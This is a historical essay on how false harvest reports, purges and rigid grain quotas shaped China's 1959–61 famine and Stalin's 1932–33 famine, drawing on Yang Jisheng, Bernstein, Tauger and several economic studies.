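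Mao was concerned with which side the critics were on and said little about whether Peng's facts were right. He complained that they had deliberately put "gain" second in a phrase about loss and gain. He placed them "thirty kilometres away from the rightists", meaning that they were close to becoming enemies of the party. He was just as dismissive of fieldwork. When investigators from the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied the communal canteens at Changli and found no merit in them, Mao mocked their report for attacking one point and ignoring everything else.

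Mao also argued that if newspapers printed one mistake by each of China's roughly 700,000 production brigades, the people would rise up and overthrow the government. This may be a reason for an autocrat to censor newspapers, but it did not apply to a private letter from a minister. Mao cited the 300,000 people who had visited a model commune in three months as evidence of popular enthusiasm. The commune was in Suiping, the county that made the first satellite claim, and by his own account the visitors were party officials.

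In another speech, included in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao complained that the critics hadn't uttered a murmur at three earlier conferences and had only mumbled at Shanghai. He took this as proof of opportunism and did not consider that they may have kept quiet because they had seen what happened to Zhou Enlai.

In August the Central Committee condemned Peng, Huang Kecheng, Zhang Wentian and Zhou Xiaozhou as an "anti-party group" (*On Inner-Party Struggle*). Huang was the army's chief of staff, Zhang a deputy foreign minister, and Zhou the party leader of Hunan, the province where Peng had seen the false figures. Peng lost his ministerial post. He wrote a letter thanking Mao for his patience in "educating and helping" him, and Mao passed it on with a comment on 9 September (Mao 1959, *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*). Red Guards beat Peng during the Cultural Revolution, and he died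 in custody in 1974.

CIA analysts later described Lushan as the first time since 1935 that a long-time comrade had openly attacked Mao's leadership. Mao probably saw it that way too, although Peng's letter was private and respectful. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, conceded in 1962 that much of the letter had been true, but upheld the verdict on the ground that Peng had led a faction.

Peng's punishment discouraged honest reporting all the more because his criticism had been moderate. He was a war hero, and he lost his career over a courteous private letter full of praise for the Leap. If he had denounced Mao publicly, officials could have concluded that it was still safe to report bad news politely. A county secretary without Peng's war record could expect no better treatment for saying that his peasants had nothing to eat.

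### From Lushan to the counties

The effect was immediate in Gansu, a poor province in the north-west. Bowdoin College's *Crop Procurement*, a student page based on Yang Jisheng's history of the famine, reports that the provincial leader, Zhang Zhongliang, was at Lushan when his colleagues at home wrote to the party leadership about severe food shortages. Mao had requested this kind of report in April, but after Lushan it counted as rightist propaganda, and Zhang joined the campaign against people who told the truth.

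Officials in Henan were frightened well before the Lushan meeting. In *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng writes that the province had labelled some 70,000 people as rightists in 1957, nearly 13 percent of the national total, and had then purged the supporters of Pan Fusheng in 1958. After Lushan it began another purge, relying mainly on struggle sessions, meetings at which colleagues or neighbours denounced the accused and often beat them. Zhang Shufan, who headed the government of Xinyang prefecture in the south-east of the province, estimated in his memoirs that officials held about 12,000 such sessions in Xinyang alone.

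One victim was Zhang Fuhong, a senior party official in Guangshan, one of Xinyang's counties. In the spring of 1959 his superior, the county party secretary Ma Longshan, sent him to try out a scheme to relieve hunger by giving each household its own output quota, as other places were doing. After Lushan the party condemned household quotas as "right opportunism". Ma then claimed the scheme had been Zhang's idea, while Zhang insisted that Ma had ordered it.

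On 11 November Ma opened a struggle session against Zhang by kicking him. County officials, and then commune officials, beat him over the following days and tore out his hair. By 16 November he could no longer eat or drink. The officials accused him of faking and dragged him from his bed for more beatings. He died on 19 November. In neighbouring Xi county, the party secretary Xu Xilan sat with a handgun at his side while others beat his deputy, Feng Peiran.

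Zhang Fuhong had carried out a practical measure against hunger when his superior wanted it. He hadn't published a criticism or sent a report to Beijing. Local officials could still quietly adjust a bad policy in the spring, but by the autumn they had to deny having done so, and a man in Ma's position could protect himself by proving that somebody else was the rightist.

### Xinyang's harvest on paper

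Xinyang had about 8.5 million people and was one of Henan's main sources of grain. It included Suiping county in 1958, so the prefecture had a reputation for record yields to keep up. During a drought in 1959, the prefectural party committee, under its secretary Lu Xianwen, adopted the slogan "Big drought, big harvest" and claimed that yields would rise.

Zhang Shufan, who was responsible for agriculture, disagreed. In early August, while the Lushan meeting was still under way, he called the county leaders together to assess the damage realistically and plant other crops to prevent a famine. After Lushan, the committee asked each county to project its harvest. According to Yu Dehong, who worked for the committee, each county gave a higher figure than the last because none wanted to report the lowest. Zhang and others found the total absurd and asked for new estimates, then asked again.

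| Estimate of Xinyang's 1959 grain harvest | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Counties' first projection | 15.0 |
| Second projection | 7.5 |
| Third projection | 3.6 |
| Zhang Shufan's own estimate | 1.5–2.0 |
| Projection behind the procurement quota | 3.2 |
| Later official figure for the real harvest | less than 1.63 |

The first projection was larger than the whole of Henan's real 1958 harvest of 12.7 million tonnes. After two rounds of questions, the county leaders had cut it by more than three-quarters, so they evidently knew that they were making the numbers up. They stopped at 3.6 million because it was a plausible improvement on the 2.8 million that the committee believed Xinyang had harvested in 1958. Of the nine members of the committee's inner group, all but Zhang accepted that the harvest would be larger than the previous year's despite the drought.

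At a provincial meeting in late August and early September, Zhang reported the committee's 3.6 million tonnes and then gave his own lower estimate. The provincial leaders were displeased and asked Lu Xianwen what was going on in Xinyang. Lu called his county secretaries together and asked for new projections. Nobody spoke at first, until one of them asked whether they hadn't already reported. Lu replied that "someone" had taken exception to the figures. They all knew whom he meant. Soon afterwards the search for rightists began, and the official who had told the truth lost his post. (Yang's English text calls this man a county head, but it almost certainly means Zhang.)

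The account of these meetings relies on people who attended them, including Zhang, who had a strong motive to remember his own estimate as accurate. But a later official account put the harvest at just under 1.63 million tonnes, well within his range.

### What the state took

Henan set Xinyang a procurement quota of 480,000 tonnes, 21,500 more than in 1958. The prefecture added about 5 percent to be safe, raising it to 502,450 tonnes. This was nearly a third of the actual harvest, which had fallen by 46 percent in a year. Officials who believed the harvest was 3.2 million tonnes thought they were taking less than a sixth of it.

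After setting aside seed and fodder, the peasants had 82 kilograms of unprocessed grain per person for the year, or about 160 grams of edible grain a day. At normal rates of consumption, that would have lasted less than five months. Another 1.8 million people working on irrigation projects consumed a large share of the available grain.

Actual procurement may have been higher still. The Henan party committee later found that prefecture, county and commune officials had together raised the original quota by more than 20 percent. Zhang Shufan, who ran the autumn grain collection despite his doubts, recalled many years later that officials took 800,000 tonnes, about half the harvest, including the peasants' rations and seed. The official documents do not support so high a figure, but even the lowest figure was enough to cause a famine.

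The figures for one commune show more clearly how a false report led to starvation. Yang quotes records from Huaidian commune in Guangshan county, where peasants harvested 5,955 tonnes in the autumn of 1959 and the commune's leaders reported 23,050. The county set a quota of 6,000 tonnes, which was a moderate 26 percent of the reported crop but slightly more than the actual crop. Officials eventually collected 5,185 tonnes, leaving 770 tonnes for food, seed and animals, and all the communal kitchens closed.

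### The search for hidden grain

When villages could not deliver their quotas, officials accused them of concealment. Xinyang's campaign against hidden grain grew out of another failed boast, Rooster Mountain commune's plan to grow 10,000 jin of rice per mu. In June 1959 the prefecture sent Li Ruiying, head of its women's federation and wife of Zhang Shufan, to report on the plan. After a month there, she and her team knew that the model commune was a fraud and its peasants were starving. She asked Lu Xianwen for 105 tonnes of grain. He refused and labelled her a right deviationist.

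Her replacement also reported that people were hungry, and Lu called him a "vacillator". The replacement seems to have been Wang Binglin, who then tried to win back Lu's favour by holding a public meeting at the commune against concealing grain. His evidence was a pile of rice husks covered with a thin layer of grain, but the meeting still pushed the campaign to a climax.

Officials in Xinyang were already punishing honest colleagues before the Lushan meeting. Li Ruiying's trouble probably began before the verdict on Peng. Lushan removed any doubt that Beijing would back men like Lu, and it let them treat their victims as targets of a national campaign.

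Local officials soon had a political explanation for every sign of hunger, so no evidence could persuade them that the grain was gone. They said that anyone who claimed to have no grain was denying the great harvest. When a kitchen closed for lack of food, they said the masses were threatening the cadres, and they treated children abandoned by the roadside as an attack on the party. By mid-October the prefecture had collected more than 350,000 tonnes of grain, and 3,751 kitchens serving 370,000 people had nothing to cook, but the searches for grain continued.

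In Guangshan county, officials beat 2,241 people, 105 of them to death, and removed 526 cadres from their posts. Liu Wencai, who directed the search for grain at Huaidian, flogged more than forty peasants, four of whom died. Yang quotes a study by Qiao Peihua that records many such cases from a small group of villages. In October 1959, officials hung Chen Xiaojia and his son Chen Guihou from a beam in the communal dining hall because they had no grain to hand over, then beat them and doused them with cold water. Both died within a week, and the two small children they left behind starved.

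According to Yang, about 93 percent of commune-level officials in Guangshan led such searches and took part in beatings. This made it even more dangerous for them to correct their figures. In August, an official who did so would have had to admit that he had exaggerated his projection. By November, he would also have had to explain why he had beaten people for failing to hand over grain he now said did not exist.

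### Roads, letters and reporters

The prefectural committee ordered local officials to stop villagers from leaving in search of food, and the roadblocks also kept witnesses from reaching the cities. Beijing had given officials a legal basis for this in an urgent notice from the Central Committee, which classed anyone who left the countryside as a vagrant, according to the journalist Ian Johnson's review of *Tombstone* for ChinaFile. Police controlled the railway stations, only party members could drive long-distance buses, and local officials beat thousands of people to death while enforcing the ban.

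Officials controlled the post as well. Michigan Public (2012) reported that the post office in Xinyang confiscated 1,200 letters begging for help. In Guangshan, postal workers found an anonymous letter to Beijing about the deaths. A counter clerk remembered that a woman with a pockmarked face had posted it, so the police rounded up and interrogated every pockmarked woman they could find. None of them had written it; the author worked in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and had seen people starving on a visit home.

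The leadership had a source outside the local party committees. Xinhua's reporters wrote confidential bulletins for senior officials about things the newspapers could not print. On a long bus ride, one reporter stationed in Xinyang saw one corpse after another in the ditches, but no passenger dared to mention them. He learned that a third of the people in some areas had died. He later told Yang that he had not dared to file a report after seeing how others had been ruined for speaking the truth.

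### The news reaches Mao

At least a million people, about one in eight residents, starved to death in Xinyang between the winter of 1959 and the spring of 1960. The South China Morning Post gives the same figure for October to April, across 15 counties. These totals come from later investigations, because the officials who would normally have reported the deaths were hiding them.

The first investigators from Beijing arrived in February 1960. O'Neill writes in *Xinyang was not the only place* that two department chiefs from the party's Central Supervision Committee concluded in May, despite many obstacles, that there had been 700,000 "abnormal deaths". Henan's party leader later admitted to more than a million. Outsiders with the authority to ask questions had uncovered, in about three months, most of a catastrophe that the regular reports had concealed.

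In October, five months after the inspectors' count, the economic planner Li Fuchun handed Mao the report on Xinyang that Dikötter mentions. It is unclear whether anyone had told Mao before then. In 1959 he had attributed the missing grain to concealment. He now blamed the deaths on sabotage. According to Johnson, Mao declared that landlords had retaken control of Xinyang, and he suspected landlords' daughters of marrying party officials and corrupting them.

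A senior inspection team then concluded that Xinyang's officials had failed to follow Beijing's orders, although they had followed them energetically. The authorities arrested and beat several thousand people, and hundreds died. Johnson argues that this made officials elsewhere even less willing to respond sensibly to the famine. This is plausible, since they could now expect punishment for admitting to famine in their own areas. An emergency directive in November brought practical relief by allowing villagers to keep private plots and trade at local markets again.

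The officials who had hidden the famine were punished at different times. In September 1960 the authorities arrested the head of one Xinyang county and criticised two others, but O'Neill notes that they still let Lu Xianwen continue as party secretary of the prefecture. Wu Zhipu, the leader of Henan, lost his position in 1961. The party accused him of "adventurism".

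## Whether false reports kept Beijing from knowing of the famine

The Chinese government did little to relieve the famine until 1961, by which time most of its victims were dead. False reporting is the most obvious explanation for the delay, since Mao received the report on Xinyang only in October 1960. Leaders may also have known about the hunger but cared more about cities, factories and exports, or the procurement system may have been too rigid to stop taking grain, whatever they knew. Historians have mostly argued the question from documents, but Fan and colleagues tried to answer it by studying how grain moved.

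### Grain movements as a sign of knowledge

Beijing decided how much grain each province sent to the rest of the country or received from it. Provincial leaders decided how much of the grain they had collected went back to villages short of food, a practice officials called sell-back. They had controlled sell-back since 1958, when Beijing began to demand only a net delivery from each province. If provincial leaders knew that their villages were starving, sell-back should have risen, and if Beijing knew too, it should have taken less grain from the worst-hit provinces.

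Fan and colleagues tested this with figures for 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. In simplified form, their equation is

*transfer* = *β* × *severity* + controls.

*Transfer* is the grain a province sent out in a given year, measured against its 1955–57 average, and *severity* is how badly the province was suffering. Each year has its own *β*, and a negative *β* means that Beijing took less from provinces that were suffering more. The equation for sell-back is the same, but there a positive *β* means that provincial leaders gave more grain back when their province was suffering more. The controls include population, rainfall and total procurement, with allowances for lasting differences between provinces and for events that affected the whole country in a given year.

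Because the death records are unreliable, Fan and colleagues measured the famine's severity in four ways. The first is how far grain output fell below its 1955–57 average, based on statistics that the government corrected after the Leap. The second is the rise in the official death rate. The third is the number of people born in each year who were still alive at the 1990 census, since famine kills infants and reduces births. The fourth is the death rate among children aged one to six, calculated from a 1988 survey in which about 460,000 women listed the children they had borne and lost. This measure doesn't rely on the officials of 1960.

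The table shows the results for the harvest measure, converted to tonnes of grain per 100 tonnes of shortfall in a province's output. Brackets mark estimates that could easily be zero.

| Year | Change in grain sent out | Change in sell-back | Change in granary stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 | (−10) |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 | (−12) |
| 1958 | (−3) | +13 | −32 |
| 1959 | (+4) | +15 | −14 |
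| 1960 | (−4) | +11 | −21 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 | −22 |

After the floods of 1954 and 1956, Beijing took much less grain from the provinces that had lost their crops. Hubei, which had sent out 370,000 tonnes in 1953, received 450,000 tonnes after the 1954 flood. In 1959 and 1960, provinces with failing harvests got no such relief, although their own leaders were already returning more grain to the villages and drawing down the granaries. Beijing did not adjust transfers to harvest losses again until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial leaders knew of the famine about two years before Beijing did.

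The other measures show a similar pattern, and a worse one for 1959, when a province sent out about 5,400 tonnes more grain than usual for each additional death per thousand inhabitants. Fan and colleagues write that sell-back rose with severity in both 1959 and 1960 on every measure. But in their tables, once they allow for the strength of the Communist Party in each province, sell-back has no clear link with the official death rate in 1959 or with child deaths in 1960. The study is a 2016 Princeton working paper marked preliminary, and no journal version seems to have followed.

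### Why transfers might have stopped responding

Provincial leaders sent scarce grain back to villages, which they would hardly have done if they thought the villages were well fed. This is fairly strong evidence that they knew of the famine. The evidence that Beijing did not know is weaker, because it consists of Beijing's failure to act, which could have had other causes.

One possible reason is the 1958 reform, in which Beijing handed sell-back to the provinces and set their net transfers on the basis of 1957 levels. Fixed transfers would not follow the harvest even if Beijing had perfect information, so the reform alone could have produced the change between 1956 and 1958 in the table. The rules allowed exceptions for a catastrophe, and millions of deaths would have qualified. The reform therefore can't fully explain two years without relief, but it makes the floods of 1954 and 1956 a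 poor comparison.

The death figures raise a different problem, because provinces that had to send out more grain had less to eat, so more of their people died. High transfers would therefore coincide with high mortality in 1959 whether or not Beijing knew about the deaths. The harvest measure largely avoids this problem, and its figure for 1959 is close to zero.

The result for 1960 is also less certain than the one for 1959. Given the margin of error, Beijing may have taken as much as 10 tonnes less for every 100 tonnes lost in 1960, close to the 12 tonnes estimated for 1961, when it certainly knew of the famine. Even the 1961 reduction was less than half that of 1954, so the size of the reduction is a poor guide to how much Beijing knew.

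Statistics on transfers cannot show whether Mao was unaware of the famine or knew and put other things first. Fan and colleagues rule out the second possibility because they think knowingly accepting millions of deaths would have been political suicide. They point out that peasants were the party's main supporters, that famines had helped bring down several Chinese dynasties, and that Mao eventually reversed his policies.

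Mao seems to have judged the danger of revolt differently. In *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a review of a collection of archival documents, the political scientist Thomas Bernstein (2013) describes one in which Mao told colleagues in March 1959 that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain. Mao evidently thought he could take a great deal without provoking a revolt. In 1959–60 the state collected 39.7 percent of the crop, or 28 percent after it sold some back.

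Mao's change of policy also doesn't show whether false reports had kept him from knowing of the famine. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) dates the first systematic response to the summer of 1960, when the government cut rations in the cities and sent recent migrants back to their villages. By then the shortage had reached the cities. Mao could have just learned that peasants were dying, or he could have known already and changed course only when the shortage threatened industrial workers, whom he mainly cared about feeding.

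### Exports and stocks in 1959–60

Fan and colleagues see the record grain exports of 1959 as further evidence of Beijing's ignorance. Net exports accounted for over 40 percent of the grain Beijing drew from the provinces that year, and about 38 percent in 1960. The government used grain to pay for foreign machinery. Party propaganda later blamed Soviet demands for debt repayment, but Fan and colleagues point out that this pressure came only after 1961.

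Grain exports made the famine worse but were not its main cause. Kasahara and Li (2020), in *Grain exports and the causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimated their effect by comparing counties that grew different crops and so had different exposure to foreign trade. In the 2017 working paper, they attributed 12 percent of the excess deaths to exports. They found that the rise in procurement rates between 1957 and 1959 had five times that effect, which implies that it accounted for about 60 percent of the deaths.

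The export of 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959 does not show whether Beijing knew of the hunger. Leaders might have exported that much because they believed the harvest was 375 million tonnes, or because they knew of the hunger but badly wanted to pay for machinery. In 1960, net exports fell by more than a third, and Beijing slightly lowered procurement after some provinces reported smaller harvests. Leaders who still believed in record crops would have had little reason to do either, so they probably knew in 1960 that grain was short, but not by how much.

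China's granaries held 16.5 million tonnes of grain in 1960, enough to feed over 80 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each, although the state could not have given all of it away without cutting off the cities. Fan and colleagues take the stock as proof that Beijing had the means to help. But local officials ran the granaries, and the vice-premier Li Xiannian later said that they commonly used the grain without telling Beijing. An official who secretly released 1,000 tonnes to a starving district saved lives, but the grain stayed on the books, which made it harder for Beijing to see which places needed help.

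Estimates of the reserves also differ widely. Meng and colleagues cite a figure of 30 million tonnes for the grain the government used up when it finally sent relief in 1961. That is nearly twice the stock that Fan and colleagues give for 1960.

Earlier relief would probably have saved many people. Fan and colleagues estimate that excess deaths fell by about four-fifths between 1960 and 1961, although villages kept less grain per head in 1961 than in any of the three previous years. Deaths also fell because many of the youngest and oldest had already died and peasants could again grow some food for themselves. Still, the drop suggests that moving grain to the right places mattered at least as much as the total supply.

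### Quotas that did not fall with the harvest

Meng and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone lying. They calculate that after procurement the villages kept enough of the 1959 harvest to provide 2,329 calories per person per day. That was more than the 1,871 they consider sufficient for heavy work and healthy children, and nearly three times the 804 they consider necessary for survival. (These figures are low because they are averages over all ages.) If the average was adequate and millions starved, some places must have kept far too little.

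The places that kept too little grain were often the productive ones. Regions that grow more grain per person normally have fewer deaths, but during the famine they had more deaths. Meng and colleagues attribute this reversal to the state taking a larger share of the expected harvest from productive regions and fixing the amount before anyone knew how much those regions would grow.

The effect is clearest in a hypothetical example of two regions where the state takes everything above 200 kilograms per person. Both harvests then fall 30 percent below expectations, about as much as China's total harvest fell between 1958 and 1960.

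| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Fixed quota | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 280 | 175 |
| Left after procurement | 80 | 125 |

The survival minimum of 804 calories a day comes to about 82 kilograms of grain a year. The productive region has fallen just below that amount and the poor region has not, even though both reported honestly. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths.

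Meng and colleagues omit Sichuan and Guizhou, two of the three provinces with the highest death rates, from their main sample. They say the sample covers about 87 percent of famine deaths, which is hard to believe. Sichuan had around 70 million people, and its death rate in 1960 was 54 per thousand, compared with a national rate of about 11 before the famine. That implies about three million extra deaths there that year, out of about ten million nationwide. They do report that their results hold for the full set of provinces.

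Fan and colleagues agree that procurement was rigid in 1959 and 1960, but they find that it had been more flexible before. From 1954 to 1958, when a province's harvest rose or fell by 100 tonnes, its procurement rose or fell by 24 to 31 tonnes. This link disappeared in 1959 and 1960 and returned in 1961, at 17 tonnes per 100. They conclude that the system could adjust when Beijing had accurate information.

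The two studies also disagree about which harvest figures the government used to set quotas. Meng and colleagues write that the government needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so it based its targets on output from two or more years earlier. If so, the quotas for 1959 would have depended mostly on harvests from before the satellite claims. Fan and colleagues write that from 1958 officials used estimates of the coming harvest instead. Their account fits 1959 better. Procurement rose sharply that year, which would be odd if officials had relied on the ordinary harvests of 1956 and 1957. In Xinyang, the quota was also based on an inflated projection made that autumn.

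Rigidity and false reporting overlap as causes. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, the 2010 version of the study by Meng and colleagues, describes a government that could not easily collect or respond to new information. In the later version, they add that the purges of 1957 had removed many statisticians and that Mao and his followers refused to believe local leaders who reported low output. They also suggest that fixed quotas protected the state against dishonesty. If a village can lower its quota by reporting a bad harvest, every village has a reason to report one. A government that ignores such reports removes that reason, but it also takes grain from villages whose harvests really have failed.

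Research on why output fell is less helpful here. In a study with Mark An, the economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang attributed about 80 percent of the collapse to excessive procurement and diverted resources. Li and Yang later lowered that share to 61 percent. Leaders who believed the false reports could have made both mistakes, but so could leaders who put industry before the peasants.

### Officials who took more to win promotion

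Some provincial leaders may have collected too much grain to advance their careers. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. Excess procurement was about 3 percent higher in provinces under alternate members. Kung and Chen calculated that political rank alone could explain nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate.

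Those figures are no longer safe to use. In 2023, the editors of the *American Political Science Review* published an "expression of concern" about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warning that the article may contain errors serious enough to make its core findings unreliable. These include mistakes in how Kung and Chen compiled their indicators, and the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung compared officials ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership and again concluded that rank affected how much grain they took. Ambition remains a plausible motive, and Wu Zhipu's career in Henan illustrates it, but nobody has established how many deaths it caused.

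Meng and colleagues found that political zeal explained little of the difference in mortality between provinces. They combined five indicators of radicalism into an index, including the scale of the 1957 purges and participation in communal dining halls. A typical difference in grain productivity between provinces had about 25 times as much effect on famine mortality as a typical difference in the index. The comparison is weak evidence against ambition as a cause because it uses only 17 provinces and its purge data came from Kung and Chen.

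Officials' ambition could also have helped to mislead Beijing. If a province delivers more grain after a bad harvest than after a good one, the delivery seems to confirm its false report of a large harvest, because grain is harder to fake than a figure. The grain that arrived in 1959 showed only how thoroughly officials had stripped the villages, but leaders who believed the harvest had been great could easily have taken it as proof.

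### What Mao had heard

Documents show that news of hunger reached the top several times before October 1960. On 25 April 1958, before the first satellite claim, the Central Committee's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports of serious food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. According to Bernstein, it recorded 1.3 million people without food in Anhui and 670,000 in Shandong, where 150,000 had left their villages. In Gansu, 795 people had died. The summary blamed local officials for failing to find the shortages and sell grain back in time, and noted that they feared being called rightists. So the hierarchy could still pass bad news upward that spring.

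Mao reacted when he heard reports of starvation. In October 1958 he expressed concern about 40,000 starvation deaths in Yunnan. Bernstein (2006) writes in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* that late that autumn Mao condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He also recognised that campaigns against rightists had pushed officials to do this. In the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starving.

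The most bitter argument is over a remark Mao made between these expressions of concern. Commenting on Li Xiannian's report about grain procurement at the Shanghai conference on 25 March 1959, he said that sharing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap Forward, and that it was "better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. Dikötter takes this as evidence that Mao knowingly accepted mass starvation. His article *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010) argues that the party's own archives contain detailed records of the horror and that Mao knew about it.

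Anthony Garnaut, another historian of the famine, accused Dikötter of misreading the document. Dikötter's critics think Mao was using starvation as a figure of speech for concentrating scarce materials on fewer industrial projects. The sentence about the even sharing of resources supports them. But the report under discussion was about grain, and Mao had just urged his colleagues to collect it relentlessly, which supports Dikötter. Bernstein takes the remark as exaggeration, like Mao's casual talk of losing half of humanity in a nuclear war, and notes that Mao was worrying about hungry peasants soon afterwards. Bernstein's reading seems the most likely because it also explains what Mao did in the following weeks.

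Whatever Mao meant, the remark was dangerous. Bernstein reports that shortly afterwards a poster in Shandong claimed Chairman Mao had ordered half the population to starve. Bernstein thinks Mao's language may have encouraged officials to collect grain even where people would die as a result. Subordinates who have learned to please a ruler listen for hints of what he wants and may act on something he never intended as an order.

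After his clash with Peng Dehuai at Lushan, Mao revived the policies he had criticised the previous autumn. Bernstein writes that Mao lost sight of the danger of starvation from late summer 1959, and that when he expressed concern again in spring 1960, he didn't press hard enough to stop the abuses. Bernstein calls this wilfulness. Mao had seen the harm such policies did in 1958, so he should have known what would happen when he repeated them, even if nobody sent him an accurate count of the dead.

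This claim about what Mao should have known is easier to support than Dikötter's claim about what he did know. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, goes further, arguing from the archives that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that the authorities deliberately ignored it. But about two-thirds of the documents in Zhou's collection date from 1961 and 1962, after Mao had ordered investigations. They are good evidence of what happened in the villages and what officials could have discovered, but much weaker evidence of what had reached Mao in the winter of 1959.

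The collection includes six cases in which investigators found that local authorities had held back letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders. One county secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters, including one to Mao from a propaganda official who was sentenced to hard labour for describing the false output figures and the starvation.

Even proof that Mao did not know of the famine would not settle who was responsible for it. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) used county records to argue against placing the blame squarely on Mao and the party leadership. But he accepts that the leadership's zeal added significantly to the death toll and that the weather added little.

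### Untold, unconvinced or unwilling to ask

Officials were hiding famine deaths in the winter of 1959–60, which is the best explanation for why Mao probably did not know how many people were dying. Leaders can also be ignorant for other reasons, some of which more honest reporting would not fix.

In early 1959, Mao did not believe reports of grain shortages. He blamed the shortfall in procurement on people hiding grain, so another such report would have done little to change his mind without evidence independent of the people he suspected.

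After Lushan, Mao also had reason not to ask whether there was a famine, because an inquiry that found one would have proved Peng more right than Peng himself had realised. Mao could have left the question to others because he suspected the answer would be unwelcome, without knowing that millions were dying. The grain statistics cannot distinguish this from honest ignorance, since the transfers would have stayed the same in both cases.

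Fan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a few local officials did report grain shortages to the Centre in 1959. The Centre expressed concern and told them to find a solution themselves. Several months later, the same officials replied that the problem was under control, although the famine had grown worse.

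## Grain estimates and the 1937 census under Stalin

Officials hid much of China's famine from Mao, but Stalin issued some of the false Soviet figures himself. In January 1933, with peasants already starving, he said the 1932 harvest was undeniably larger than the previous one (Tauger 1991, *The 1932 Harvest and the Famine of 1933*). A year later he told a party congress that the Soviet Union had 168 million people, over seven million more than his statisticians had estimated. His officials also sent him false reports, but in these two cases they were often trying to match a number he had already announced.

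### The harvest of 1932

The official Soviet figure for the 1932 grain harvest is 69.9 million tonnes, slightly more than the 69.5 million for 1931. Tauger (2001), in *Natural Disaster and Human Actions in the Soviet Famine of 1931-1933*, checked it against the grain that left the villages. After subtracting the seed, food and fodder the state sent back, state procurement and private sales removed 18.8 million tonnes from the 1931 harvest but only 13.7 million from the 1932 harvest. If the official harvest figures were right, the countryside kept about 51 million tonnes from the 1931 harvest and 56 million from the 1932 harvest, so peasants had more grain in the famine winter than in the winter before it. The 1932 crop must therefore have been much smaller than the government claimed.

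To find out how much smaller the harvest was, Tauger used the annual reports that collective farms sent in afterward. These reports show much lower yields than the published statistics, especially in the two regions where the famine was severe.

| | Official yield, 1932 (kg per hectare) | Yield in farm reports | Share of collective farms reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 680 | 560 | 40% |
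| Ukraine | 800 | 510 | 47% |
| North Caucasus | 610 | 390 | 87% |

Tauger concludes that the country harvested 50 to 55 million tonnes, and perhaps less. He trusts the farm reports because farms wrote them after procurement, when reporting a low figure could no longer reduce their quotas. This is a good argument, but a chairman who had hidden grain from the collectors in October still had reason to understate the harvest, since he could hardly declare that grain a few months later. The national average also leaves out more than half the farms.

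In *The Years of Hunger* (2004), Davies and Wheatcroft accept that the harvest was poor but think Tauger's estimate is too low. Their earlier estimate, made by lowering the official figure according to rainfall, was 56 million tonnes, give or take 10 percent. They also recalculated Tauger's average yield, weighting each region by its sown area, and got 620 kilograms per hectare instead of the 540 in his 1991 article. Over the whole grain area of nearly 100 million hectares, that difference comes to 8 million tonnes.

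The recalculation was wrong because Davies and Wheatcroft had given Western Siberia 30 million hectares of grain, while the figure in their source was 4.4 million. Tauger pointed this out in *The Years of Hunger, Mark Tauger's findings about the 1932 Soviet grain*, where he also accuses them of trying to discredit him. Wheatcroft later acknowledged a transcription error. With the error corrected, the farm reports point to about 54 million tonnes, within Davies and Wheatcroft's own range of 50 to 62 million. Although the two sides argue bitterly, their estimates overlap, and the official figure is well above both.

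The official figure was so high partly because nobody had measured the crop. According to Tauger, the published "harvests" of these years were estimates or guesses officials made before the harvest. In the summer of 1932 a senior statistician told Otto Schiller, a German agricultural expert, to expect slightly more grain than in 1931, and the government later published almost exactly that. Some of the error may have been honest, because Tauger argues that the crops looked healthier than they were, even to the peasants who grew them. But the government kept the estimate even after collectors failed to find the grain.

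### Shortage reports and charges of sabotage

In May 1932 the government lowered its procurement plan for the coming harvest. It also promised farms that from 15 January, once they had completed their deliveries, they could sell what was left at market prices. Tauger stresses this date in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko* (2024). In July, many alarming reports about the crop reached Moscow. The defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, wrote from the North Caucasus that weeds had overrun the fields. At this stage Stalin was willing to blame his own administration, and he attacked the agriculture commissariat for ploughing up ever more land and neglecting yields.

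Moscow also cut some quotas as collections fell behind, including three cuts to Ukraine's that totaled 2.3 million tonnes. It sent special commissions to the main grain regions. A September decree refused seed loans to all farms, but the state later granted them. The state collected 18.5 million tonnes from the 1932 harvest, down from 22.8 million in 1931. The real harvests of the two years may have been about the same size. If so, peasants surrendered a smaller share in 1932, but after a bad year they had no reserves left.

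Stalin lowered the quotas but treated the shortfall as a crime. In August 1932 a new law imposed the death penalty for stealing grain from collective farms. In November he called for a "crushing blow" against peasants who supported "sabotage" of the collections. Internal passports followed in December. In January 1933 he and the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus to look for food. If the harvest had been 70 million tonnes, as he believed or claimed, someone was withholding a great deal of grain. Mao came to the same conclusion about Chinese grain in 1959.

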